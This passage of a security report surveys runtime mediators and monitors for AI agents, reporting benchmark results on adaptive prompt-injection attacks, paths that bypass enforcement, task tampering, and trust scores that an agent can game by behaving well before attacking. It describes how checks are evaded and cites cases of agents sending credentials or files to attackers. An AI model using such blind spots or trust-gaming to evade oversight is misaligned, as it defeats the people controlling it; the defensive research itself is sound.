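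They then worked out what would happen to each path under eight designs. An action counts as checked if it crosses an enforcement point. It counts as prevented if something other than the policy, such as a network filter, blocks it. It counts as bypassed if nothing checks or blocks it. The table shows the number of paths with each outcome.

| Design | What the check can read | Checked | Prevented | Depends on set-up | Bypassed |
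|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway | Content of relayed tool calls | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Gateway, with direct network access blocked | Content of relayed tool calls | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| As above, with local tool servers behind the gateway | Content of relayed tool calls | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Harness permissions | Tool name, arguments and session | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
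| Harness permissions and gateway | All of the above | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| In-process policy engine | Argument values | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Kernel | File paths, network addresses and process history | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Five paths bypass every design except the kernel:

- file or network operations that the harness's own process performs directly
- requests that pass through a helper program on the same computer
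- jobs that a scheduler runs later
- programs that keep running after the tool call has ended
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness

No combination of the other designs checks these five paths. Adding a gateway to harness permissions gives the mediator more information about each tool call, but the number of checked paths stays at five. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining designs outside the kernel adds information without increasing coverage.

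This claim is slightly too strong. They say a gateway may check a tool call nested inside another tool, which harness permissions miss, so combining the two could sometimes cover an extra path. The first of the five paths is also debatable. Their example is Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files, but Claude Code originally asked the user to approve every write, so a harness can evidently check some of these operations.

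Only tools whose effects stay entirely in the harness's memory bypass the kernel design. Harness permissions cover those tools, so the two designs complement each other.

### What the test runs found

To test these predictions, Toyoda and colleagues replayed the same 15 actions under each design, without a language model. Before each run, they confirmed that the mediator refused an action its policy forbade. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and the software compared this with the mediator's log. A refusal counted only if the kernel record showed that the action had not taken place.

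The results matched the predictions for the types of action tested. A gateway alone checked only the HTTP tool calls. Blocking direct network access prevented two more actions. Harness permissions combined with a gateway checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included writing files and reading credentials, took effect unchecked.

The kernel run, which used ActPlane, had almost the opposite result. ActPlane checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and killing one. The other eight bypassed it. These were all seven tool calls and one network message that its hooks did not cover. The 13 paths in the table are therefore an upper limit for a kernel-level mediator with all the necessary hooks. ActPlane and the harness permissions together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, but the team did not run that combination.

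Low coverage limits even a very accurate mediator. If a share *c* of harmful actions reaches the mediator and it refuses a share *d* of those, it stops

$$c \times d$$

of the total. With *c* at 7/15 and *d* at 99%, that is about 46%. Perfect decisions would add less than half a percentage point, while covering one more of the 15 actions would add 6.6 points. (This assumes that harmful actions are spread evenly over the 15, which an attacker has no reason to do.)

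The study has several limits. The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 paths, and the rest of the table comes from analysing the designs. The runs tested only one of the five paths that bypass everything outside the kernel, which was direct operations by the harness. ActPlane failed to load on two other kernel versions. On the version that worked, it ran in a mode that its developers use to observe actions and kill processes afterwards, not to block actions in advance. Finally, "checked" doesn't mean that the mediator decided correctly, since a gateway that approved every payment would still count as checking them.

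### Where current products fit

Toyoda and colleagues also sorted dozens of existing systems into the eight designs, mostly from their documentation. Gateways were the largest group, and ActPlane was the only kernel-level policy system. AgentBouncer, which Joos and Pradel published the same month, also checks system calls.

When Microsoft (2026) introduced its Agent Governance Toolkit, it described a policy engine that "intercepts every agent's action before execution". In the guardscope tests, which set the engine up as a simple gateway, it checked only HTTP tool calls. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* claims less, describing the toolkit as application-level software and recommending adding containers and network rules underneath. It also warns that if a developer forgets to load a policy, the toolkit allows every action while its dashboard may still show the agent as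 "governed".

Claude Code has a mediator in its harness, a classifier that reviews tool calls in auto mode and blocks those it labels dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would be the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August. Users' settings can reduce the share of actions the classifier reviews. In June, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Auto mode now ignores any user rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, because such a rule would let commands skip the classifier.

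In June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop advanced AI, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, which calls the harness a "natural control point" because agents' actions pass through it. Ordinary tool calls do, but the guardscope runs show that other actions can take effect without a check in the harness. The Forum also recommends controls outside the harness, including sandboxes and limits on network access.

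### Seeing an action without understanding it

A mediator with wider coverage often has less information about each action. In the kernel, a network connection appears as an address and a port number, and encryption usually hides the content, so installing software can look the same as stealing data. AgentSentinel, the event monitor that Joos and Pradel compared with AgentBouncer, couldn't read the full web address or content of a request. It classified the connection to the attacker as safe in 32 of 100 network attacks. AgentBouncer, which sends traffic through a proxy that can read web requests, made this mistake in two.

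Defences that read only the conversation can miss attacks whose tool calls look normal. One of them, Drift, compares tool calls with a plan. It stopped none of the 170 attacks that came from a malicious tool or from code planted in the project, because the tool calls looked normal. AgentBouncer stopped 93% of these attacks.

AgentBouncer combines the two kinds of evidence by giving a language model the user's task, the tool call and the agent's stated reason along with the system call. An average programming task required 28,167 decisions. Fixed rules and stored decisions settled all but about eight, which went to the language model. The average task still took 108 seconds instead of 60. The model also lacked some of the evidence it needed. In one type of attack, it was shown which start-up file the agent was changing but not what the agent was writing there, and 5 of 20 attempts succeeded.

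In *AgentKernel* (2026), one component evaluates the purpose of a tool call and where its inputs came from, then lists the permitted operations. The kernel starts enforcing that list before the tool runs, so even a malicious tool can't go beyond it. This protection depends on the list being correct, and a permitted operation may still be harmful with different content.

A mediator can also test an action before allowing it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes running a command in a sandbox and giving the approver a report of its effects. In one test, a user asked for a deployment tool that also overwrote the project's source code. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command, which was exactly what the user had requested, but the sandbox report showed the damage. The median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw record, and a typical decision took 3.2 seconds. This method suits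 changes to files and databases, but a payment or an email to a real person would be much harder to rehearse.

### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox restricts which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. Egress limits restrict its outgoing network connections. Neither requires knowing an action's purpose, so both can protect paths on which a mediator has too little information or none. The Frontier Model Forum notes that, like least privilege, they also limit the damage if a prompt injection succeeds.

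In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and Claude sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 trials. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that defences based on the user's intentions had nothing unusual to detect, because the instructions came from the user. Limits on file access and outgoing connections would have worked whatever the reason for the request.

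Sandboxes also reduce how often an agent asks the user for permission. Claude Code's sandbox allows writing only inside the project folder and blocks network access by default. Within those limits the agent can mostly work without asking, and permission prompts fell by 84%.

The operating system should enforce such limits where possible, according to *Stop Means Stop* (2026). The alternative is to wrap every tool in checking code, but a developer who misses one tool leaves it unchecked. Network enforcement needs a separate restriction on files and local connections if an agent can do damage through them.

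Egress limits can still be too coarse. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and can contact only approved addresses, which must include Anthropic's own service. An outside report showed that planted instructions could make Claude upload a user's files through that service to an attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic fixed this by adding a mediator on that route to check that each request carries the session's own credential.

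Isolation can also hide an agent from the people who monitor it. Companies found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export its event logs afterwards, but they can't use them to watch an attack as it happens.

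## Do mediators hold against attackers who adapt?

So far, mediators have resisted attacks much better than detectors. In published tests, attackers who adapted to the defence beat most detectors and specially trained models, but they usually reached their goal against a mediator in fewer than 10% of cases. However, nobody has yet published an attack on mediators that used as much knowledge and effort as the attacks that broke the detectors. An attacker may also not need to beat the mediator, because the policy may permit the harmful action.

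### What retries do to a low rate

Most attack success rates come from a fixed set of attacks that researchers chose in advance and tried once each. A real attacker who emails an agent can send another email if the first one fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. To keep that chance below 1% over 100 attempts, a defence would have to hold the success rate to about 0.01% per attempt.

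Benchmarks are too small to establish a rate that low. Suppose a defence stops all 629 attacks in the first version of AgentDojo. The true attack success rate could still be nearly 0.5%, by the 3/*n* rule used earlier for false alarms. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 38% chance of succeeding at least once. This estimate favours the defence, because it assumes that the attacker's attempts are no better than the benchmark's.

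Real attempts are not independent, though. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 working as a coding agent against an adaptive attacker. The attack success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. The formula predicts 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The gap probably arises because some tasks are much harder to attack than others.

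An average failure rate of 1% could mean that every task fails one time in a hundred, or that one task in a hundred fails every time. Retrying helps the attacker a great deal in the first case, but only helps in the second if the attacker finds the weak task. An exact rule is more like the second case. The expenses agent's mediator blocks payment to an unlisted supplier on the hundredth attempt for the same reason as on the first. Small changes in wording can change a detector's verdict, so an attacker who learns which wordings fail can do better than chance.

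Repeated attempts can also get past a human reviewer. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, simulated an agent whose only protection was a person approving risky actions. Even when the simulated reviewer caught 90% of harmful requests and never tired, 92.6% of runs ended in a severe action, because the attacker could keep asking. The team recommends a limit on requests per run, after which the software refuses automatically.

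### What a fair test needs

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that defences should be tested against attackers who know how they work. This is a standard assumption in computer security, since designs leak and many are already public. Against MELON, a prompt injection detector, their automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge.

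More information doesn't always help an automated attacker. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that is normally told only how often each version of its injection worked. When they also gave it a detector's scores and the reasons for each failure, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. It seems to have focused on getting past the detector and written text that was less likely to persuade the agent.

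The test also needs to give the attacker a realistic budget. Nasr and colleagues allowed their attacker a large amount of computing, reasoning that a defence isn't secure if a day on rented hardware can break it. Ma and colleagues wanted a benchmark that other researchers could afford to run, so they limited their attacker to six rounds of revision. Doubling the limit to twelve raised the attacker's success rate against the same detector from 28.0% to 30.8%.

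Tests should include human attackers as well. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded every time. This doesn't mean that a typical participant could beat every defence, but a deployed agent may also face many attackers, of whom only one has to succeed.

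Finally, the test has to measure task success alongside the attack success rate. Narisetty and colleagues would also count how often the system asks the user for approval, because each request gives the attacker a chance to deceive the user.

Even a test with all these parts can't prove that a defence is secure. It can reveal weaknesses, but if every attack fails, there may still be a weakness that these particular attackers didn't find.

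### What happened to detectors and trained models

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences and achieved success rates above 90% against most of the 12. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. Two of the defences mainly targeted jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and the rest targeted prompt injection.

Some of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request, and prompt sandwiching repeats the request after the outside text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Training the model to ignore injections worked no better. Adapting the attacks raised their success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, from 2% to 96%.

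The team also tested four separate detectors that screen text for injections. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard.

MELON comes closest to being a mediator because it examines tool calls. It runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and treats any call that appears in both runs as a sign of injection. But it uses the calls to infer whether an injection is present, and doesn't check whether the user's task permits the calls.

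*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) had already found a similar pattern. On 16 AgentDojo cases, the attack success rate against a detector based on a language model rose from zero to 31% with adaptive attacks. Against a defence that relied on instructions to the model, it rose from 6% to 44%. Without any defence, it rose from 6% to 56%, so both defences still helped somewhat.

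None of the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* was a mediator, so its results aren't evidence about Progent or CaMeL. An attacker can beat a detector by rewording text until it looks harmless and still persuades the agent, but rewording can't add a supplier to a list that only the company can edit. To beat a mediator, an attacker has to reach the goal through permitted calls, find an action path that the mediator doesn't check, or corrupt the policy or the facts it relies on.

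### Adaptive tests of mediators

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Their adaptive attack targeted the only part of Progent that isn't fixed code, the language model that writes and updates its policy.

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

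The defence held, but this was a weak test. The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, perhaps because wording meant to persuade the policy-writing model was less persuasive to the agent. The team tried only one attack template, on eight user tasks in each of three settings. In one setting no attack succeeded even without a defence, so only the other two are useful for comparison. The team also did not try an attack that used only permitted tools. They are open about these limits, but their employer, LaunchSafe, builds security products on the same principle as Progent.

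Toyoda and colleagues call this the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor. That claim is too strong, because Shi and colleagues, who built Progent, had already attacked its policy-writing model. Narisetty and colleagues report that those attacks succeeded between about 0.5% and 4.2% of the time. Dang also tested Praetor against adaptive attacks.

The most substantial addition is the work by Ma and colleagues, who tested ten defences, including Progent and three others that constrain the agent's actions. They used 389 attack cases from AgentDojo and five models. These are some of the results with GPT-4o mini as the agent:

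| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without attacks | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Trained model that removes injections | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Drift | Checks calls against a plan, with a language model as judge | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | Checks calls against a policy | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
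| ROPE | Checks where sensitive arguments came from | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan and tracks data | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The adapted attack sometimes succeeds less often than the fixed one because Ma and colleagues required it to use newly written text. A real attacker could use whichever worked better, so 8.2% is a fairer attack success rate for Progent here than 7.7%. Adaptation raised the rate against Progent on three of the five models and lowered it on two, and the rate never exceeded 8.2%. Against Drift, which relies more on a language model's judgement during the run, adaptation more than doubled the rate on every model.

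The results also depended on how much the user's request left open. With PIGuard, adapted attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% when it left the action itself to outside text, such as a to-do list. Mediators mostly avoided this problem, because Progent and Drift often allow only reading for such vague requests. One exception was Progent with DeepSeek-v4-Flash, where the rate on the most open-ended requests rose from 4.2% (one case out of 24) to 20.8% (five cases). With so few cases, the increase may not mean much.

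Progent did much worse on AgentDyn, the benchmark with more open-ended tasks. With Progent, a GPT-4o mini agent completed only 6.7% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 46.7% without a defence. The fixed attack succeeded in 15.2% of cases and the adapted attack in 12.7%, both higher than the 6.7% task completion rate.

These tests are still easier on mediators than the tests by Nasr and colleagues were on detectors. The automated attacker didn't know which defence it faced and had only six rounds. For Progent and Drift, it also practised against a different policy-writing or planning model from the one in the final test. Adapted attacks on PIGuard succeeded 28.0% of the time in the test by Ma and colleagues and 71% in the one by Nasr and colleagues, which suggests how much these limits could matter, though the agents and test cases also differed. Nobody has published a comparable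 test of Progent or CaMeL against attackers with full knowledge of the defence, a large budget and human help.

### Rates, rules and proofs

A detection rate measures how well a detector did on a sample of attacks, so it is weak evidence of how the detector will do against an attacker who can keep writing new ones. A rule such as "never pay an unlisted supplier" applies regardless of the attack's wording, even if the injection has completely fooled the agent.

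Aljumaily and colleagues tested their rules against a simulated model that always obeys the attacker and tries every variation of every attack. Behind their strictest monitor, which ties permissions to the task, an attack succeeded in 23% of runs. None of the successful attacks were severe ones, such as running commands or changing equipment settings. The monitor was working code, so this result doesn't depend on guesses about how easily a model gives in.

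A fixed set of attacks may not expose the gaps in a rule. The team wrote a simple set of checks on arguments and a more careful set. In the simulation, a single attempt succeeded 15% of the time against either set. Over 25 attempts, with the attacker varying the arguments, the rate rose to 85% against the simple checks and 31% against the careful ones, and was 8% against the task-bound monitor. The exact rates depend on assumptions about the model, but the gaps in the rules are real. Of 33 variations of harmful calls, the simple checks would have allowed 18, the careful checks 6 and the task-bound monitor 1.

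A detector can look better than a rule when the attacks are fixed. In the team's test with a real model, Qwen2.5-7B, the task-bound monitor let 7.7% of attacks through, while a combination of spotlighting and a detector stopped the model from obeying any of them.

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including attacks that nobody has thought of. Zhang and colleagues prove that the rules of their mediator, ActGov, never permit what the stated safety conditions forbid. To extend this guarantee to the agent, they assume that no action can take effect without passing ActGov's check and that nobody can tamper with the checker. In the guardscope tests, some actions took effect unchecked under every design, so an operator would need separate evidence that every action is checked.

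A mediator gives weaker assurance when a language model chooses its policy. In *Only What You've Signed up For*, Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026) built a mediator into a diffusion language model, which drafts a whole output and then revises it several times. At each revision, the mediator limits tool names and sensitive arguments to values that the policy allows. With correct policies supplied in advance, no attack succeeded, including adaptive ones. The researchers also tested policies chosen by a language model, and say that blocking every attack depends on the model choosing accurately.

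### Harm that the rules permit

Suppose Northside Paper is on the expenses agent's list of suppliers and is owed $180. Someone changes the invoice total to $280. The supplier is listed and the total is below $500, so the mediator follows its policy and allows the payment, and the company loses $100.

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, use the term task tampering for attacks that change the outcome of an agent's existing task rather than giving it a new one. In one of their 90 test cases, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The user has said the platform's order record determines the refund. The record lists $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives $1,074.99. The refund is part of the task, so a policy that blocked the refund tool would also block the correct outcome.

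Without a defence, these attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time on average across five models. Progent reduced this only to 15.4%, while task success without attacks fell from 95.3% to 74.9%. In the runs the team examined in detail, Progent blocked 5 of 64 harmful calls by one model and 3 of 52 by another. The team had not adapted the attacks to Progent, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

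Progent does badly here because its policy has to allow the tool and often can't specify the right value in advance. The agent finds that value while it works, in text that other people may have written. Comparing each refund with the order record would stop the inflated refund, much as the airline checks compared cancellations with the booking database. But someone would have to decide beforehand which record to check for each kind of decision. In 38 of the 90 cases the harm was in free text, such as the body of an email, where a list of permitted values doesn't help.

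CaMeL was much more secure because it required values such as amounts and recipients to come from trusted fields. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time, but the agent completed only 13.3% of its tasks when there was no attack.

The attacks that got past the strictest monitor in the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues were of the same general kind, including false statements in a report the agent was allowed to write and a harmful link in an email it was allowed to send. The team rated the average harm at only 0.69 out of 10, but they based severity on the tool used, so writing a file always scored 3, however harmful its contents.

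In the simulation, asking a person to review even minor actions once the agent had read untrusted text reduced these successes from 23% to 9% of runs. But a reviewer can catch a false report only by knowing or checking the facts, and the simulation used an assumed detection rate.

Limits on amounts are more dependable because they don't require anyone to spot the tampering. Even if an attacker altered a hundred invoices, the expenses policy would keep the agent from paying out more than $500 in total.

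## Should a behaviour score change what an agent may do?

A behaviour score should change what an agent may do, as long as it can only remove permissions and the most harmful actions have fixed limits that it can't lift. Fixed limits, such as a supplier list or a $500 limit, apply whether or not anyone suspects the agent. A behaviour score lets the mediator restrict the agent further when a run looks wrong, for instance by removing its right to send email, asking a person before each payment, or suspending it. There is still little evidence that this helps. Few systems that combine scores with fixed limits have been tested against an attacker who adapted to them, and in the most detailed breakdown of results, fixed rules accounted for most of the benefit.

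### Weighing risk against need

The US military and intelligence agencies considered this idea long before there were AI agents. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) trace it in *RATION* to a 2004 report by JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government. Controls on classified documents normally require a person to have the right clearance and to need the information. McGraw (2009), in *Risk Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, a National Security Agency presentation, asked whether completing a mission could matter more than preserving those controls.

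The concept paper *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)* describes a system that would estimate the risk of each request in real time from the person, the computer, the location and the value of the information. If the risk was too high, the policy could still let an urgent need outweigh it, so troops under heavy fire might receive a document they couldn't normally see. The paper gave 2016 as the earliest date for full implementation, and Du and colleagues say few organisations have adopted the approach.

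*SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and permissions in agents, proposes a similar test that allows an action only if its risk is within the limit set by the system's current level of trust.

### When is an alarm enough to stop an action?

A simple version of this trade-off needs three numbers. Let *p* be the probability that an attacker has compromised the agent, *B* the benefit of the action if the agent is working properly, and *H* the harm if it isn't. Refusing the action gains and loses nothing. Allowing it is worth, on average,

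$$(1-p)B - pH$$

which is positive when

$$p < \frac{B}{B+H}$$

In the earlier example, attackers hijack one session in 10,000, and the detector catches 90% of hijacks and flags 1% of harmless sessions. An alarm is then 90 times likelier in a hijacked session, so the odds of compromise after an alarm are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = 90 \times \frac{1}{9{,}999} \approx 0.009$$

and *p* is about 0.9%. The table applies the rule to two actions with a benefit of 1.

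| Harm if compromised | Threshold | Before any alarm (*p* = 0.01%) | After an alarm (*p* = 0.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | Allow | Allow |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Allow | Stop |

Because so few alarms are real, it makes sense to stop only actions that could do serious harm. The system could also hold an action until a person reviews it. If a review counts as a loss of 0.25 and the reviewer is always right, asking is better than allowing whenever *pH* exceeds 0.25. After an alarm, *pH* is about 9 for the more harmful action and 0.18 for the other, so only the more harmful one is worth a review. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) proposes also consulting a person when the model's assessment of a request is uncertain.

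The rule depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. In some of the evaluations that *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* audits, about half the test runs were attacks. A detector calibrated on such data would estimate *p* at 99% after the same alarm, and the mediator would stop both actions. The strength of an alarm as evidence also depends on the kind of attack. An alarm from the crude detector in *AgentDrift* multiplies the odds of a full hijack by about 8 but the odds of a partial hijack by 0.78, so it is weak evidence against a partial hijack.

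If an attacker imitates normal behaviour so well that the score carries no information, *p* stays at 0.01% and both actions go ahead. On average that is still the right decision if the one-in-10,000 estimate is correct. But the estimate is a guess, and it may be far too low for an agent that someone has targeted. Severe actions therefore need limits that don't depend on *p*, such as a $500 cap, which limits *H*.

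For the same reason, the absence of an alarm shouldn't give an agent more freedom. With this detector, a session without an alarm appears about ten times less likely to be a hijack, which would be enough to allow an action with a harm of 50,000 that the rule would otherwise refuse. But if the hijacker imitates the agent perfectly, the absence of an alarm doesn't make a hijack any less likely, and the expected harm from allowing that action is five times its benefit.

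### Attestation on supercomputers

*Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) reports that AI agents are already a significant workload on at least one production supercomputing cluster, and that they work faster and with more trial and error than human users. An agent there usually has all of its user's permissions, and its encrypted connection to its model provider could carry stolen data out.

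Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, propose behavioural attestation for this setting. Unlike attestation of a hosted model, it gives signed evidence of what an agent did, not of which software produced an answer. Their system, AEGIS, works in four steps:

1. A signed profile lists the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, with limits on running time, memory and data sent. People can write the profile, or a language model can derive it from the task. AEGIS ties it to the agent's job number so that nobody can substitute a looser one.
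2. A program on each computer watches six kinds of system call, including opening files, connecting to the network and starting programs. Every second it sends a signed record to a central verifier.
3. The verifier compares the record with the profile. It also looks for patterns across agents, such as one agent writing a file that another soon reads, which might be a way of passing on stolen data.
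4. The response depends on how serious the violation is. AEGIS can slow the agent down, remove its access to shared files, suspend its job, or end the job and cancel its credentials.

On real hardware, AEGIS detected all four types of attack in all three trials of each. Detection took about half a second, because the attacks started halfway through the one-second reporting interval. By then, the agents had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes, which is enough for a password or an access key. AEGIS is therefore not a mediator in the strict sense, because the first forbidden action takes effect before the verifier detects it.

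AEGIS raised no alerts in six harmless workflows with 42 actions in total. With so few actions, the actual false positive rate could still be about 7% per action. In a separate controlled test, switching off any one of four specialised checks let one of the four attacks through. One of those checks, which looks for known injection text, is off by default.

AEGIS checks declared rules and doesn't estimate the probability that an agent has been compromised. This makes its decisions easier to predict, but a hijacked agent that stays within a loose profile breaks no rules. Li and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to the profile.

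### Combined systems under attack

RATION, which Du and colleagues developed at the AI company Perplexity, uses behaviour more directly. It sets a threshold at the 95th percentile for each of three quantities recorded in past harmless runs of similar tasks: the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact outsiders, and the amount of text processed. If a call would take the agent past a threshold, RATION holds the call, asks the agent to reconsider, and then raises that threshold by half, so an agent that persists can eventually continue. RATION blocks outright any call that breaks a fixed rule, such as an email to an address the user didn't authorise.

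On AgentDyn, fixed rules drawn from the user's request cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 9.1%. A list of tools used in similar past tasks reduced it to 5.9%, and the behaviour thresholds reduced it to 1.4%. But when there were no attacks, the thresholds lowered task success from 70.0% to 63.3%. On a set of telecom tasks, the attack success rate was 6.4% with or without the thresholds.

Du and colleagues then attacked RATION on the telecom tasks with two automated attackers that knew how it worked and could run the agent up to 200 times per task. The attack success rate rose to 12.0% with one attacker and 15.7% with the other. Every successful attack altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION treats as trusted. When the team restored the descriptions from a trusted copy and let the attackers adapt again, each attacker's success rate fell to 1.2%. This test resembles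 the search attacks that broke the detectors more closely than the published tests of Progent or CaMeL do, but it covered only one kind of task and had no human attackers.

*ATrust* (2026) describes a defence that can extend an agent's trust to new sources during a run. With this defence, the attack success rate on AgentDyn rose from 3.61% to 8.26% under an automated adaptive attack, and to 12.11% under a handwritten attack on the step that extends trust. Without a defence, the rate was 50.19%.

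Other combinations have had weaker tests. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) gives each agent a trust score that starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after every refused or anomalous call. The agent loses its right to change data after two such calls in a row and goes into a sandbox after three. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 33.2% to zero. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and the result doesn't separate the trust score's effect from that of the other rules, which include checks on where sensitive arguments came from.

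### Trust earned slowly and then abused

An attacker who knows that good behaviour earns trust can behave well to gain that trust and then attack. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) tested this with groups of agents discussing a question, where one agent tried to persuade the others of a wrong answer. Here trust determines how much weight the agents give each other's views, not what they may do. With GPT-5 mini, the attacker succeeded 19% of the time when the group had no trust scores. Scores based on ten warm-up questions cut this to 2%. But when the attacker answered the warm-up questions correctly on purpose, its success rate rose to 83%. Rechecking trust on a random fifth of later questions lowered it to 35%.

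An agent can also keep its score up by mixing attacks with normal work. In a case study in *DynaTrust* (2026), an agent made 20 attacks over 100 turns. Its score partly recovered between attacks and did not fall below the limit until turn 69.

Some scoring formulas make this problem worse. In *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), agents with a score below 0.3 can't write or delete shared memories. Bad behaviour lowers the score by more than good behaviour raises it, but each new event counts for less as an agent's history grows. By the published formula, a new agent with a perfect score would lose write and delete access after about 27 pieces of flagged content, while an agent with the same score and 1,000 earlier events would lose it after about 290.

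A slow decline in an agent's score can also go unnoticed. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) simulated a policy that withdraws permissions at once when the score drops sharply. When the drop was sudden, the agent had more authority than its score justified for an average of 0.8 of the 20 time steps. When the same decline was gradual, the average rose to between 15.9 and 18.9 steps. A policy that compared the score with fixed levels reduced this to about 10 steps for gradual declines. The simulation involved no real agent or attacker.

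The best reply to all of these is to let scores only reduce permissions. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) partly follows this principle. Its mediator's checks on a session's purpose can only make a decision stricter. Its language-model reviewer can freely raise the estimated risk of an action, but can lower it only with a separately validated clearance. If an agent starts with only the permissions its task requires, an attacker who earns a perfect score gains nothing beyond them. Letting scores only reduce permissions gives up half of the original military idea, in which an urgent need could widen access.

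Stricter decisions can still reduce task success. On 60 tasks where the agent used a malicious add-on, ClawSentry lowered it from 31.7% to 25.0%, but agents completed 98.7% of tasks with harmless add-ons.

### Poisoned baselines and provoked alarms

An attacker can also poison the baseline. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) notes that security-log detectors that keep learning may stop flagging an anomaly if it lasts long enough. A few odd runs have little effect on a 95th-percentile threshold like RATION's, but an attacker who controls more than 5% of the recorded runs could push it much higher. Du and colleagues built their thresholds from runs without attacks, so their results don't show how much this matters.

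*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests comparing behaviour with a fixed reference that people have checked. An attacker can't gradually shift such a reference, but it goes out of date when the agent's work or model changes, and someone then has to check a new one.

Allowing scores to reduce permissions but never expand them doesn't help when the attacker wants to stop the agent from working. AgentCap's sample banking policy requires a trust score of at least 0.8 to send money, and one refused call takes even a perfect score down to 0.7. An agent that had the starting score of 0.8 before the refusal would need 79 normal actions to recover. Anyone who can trick the agent into attempting one forbidden call could delay its payments. AEGIS might have a similar weakness, because an attacker with an agent on the same cluster could try to set off the alert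 for files that one agent writes and another reads.

A milder response limits the damage. If a person has to approve payments after an alarm, the work slows down but doesn't stop. The mediator can also restrict only the permissions related to the alarm, so an agent suspected of leaking data can still read files and write drafts. However, attackers could flood the reviewer with requests.

### Decisions that users can't contest

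A fixed rule is easy to dispute because a user can point out, for example, that a supplier should be on the approved list. A score is harder to dispute, especially if it depends on the agent's past. In the simulation by Shihab and colleagues, two agents with identical current readings for trust, stability and risk could end up at levels 0 and 3 on a permission scale of 0 to 5, solely because their histories differed. This gap may persist while the readings stay the same.

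The RAdAC paper proposes that the system store the reasons for every decision, and AgentCap records the exact reason for each refusal. Du and colleagues suggest showing the user which threshold the agent crossed and the measured quantity. A user who learns that the agent has made 40 tool calls on a task that rarely takes more than 25 can judge whether the extra work makes sense, which they couldn't do from a risk score of 0.7 alone.

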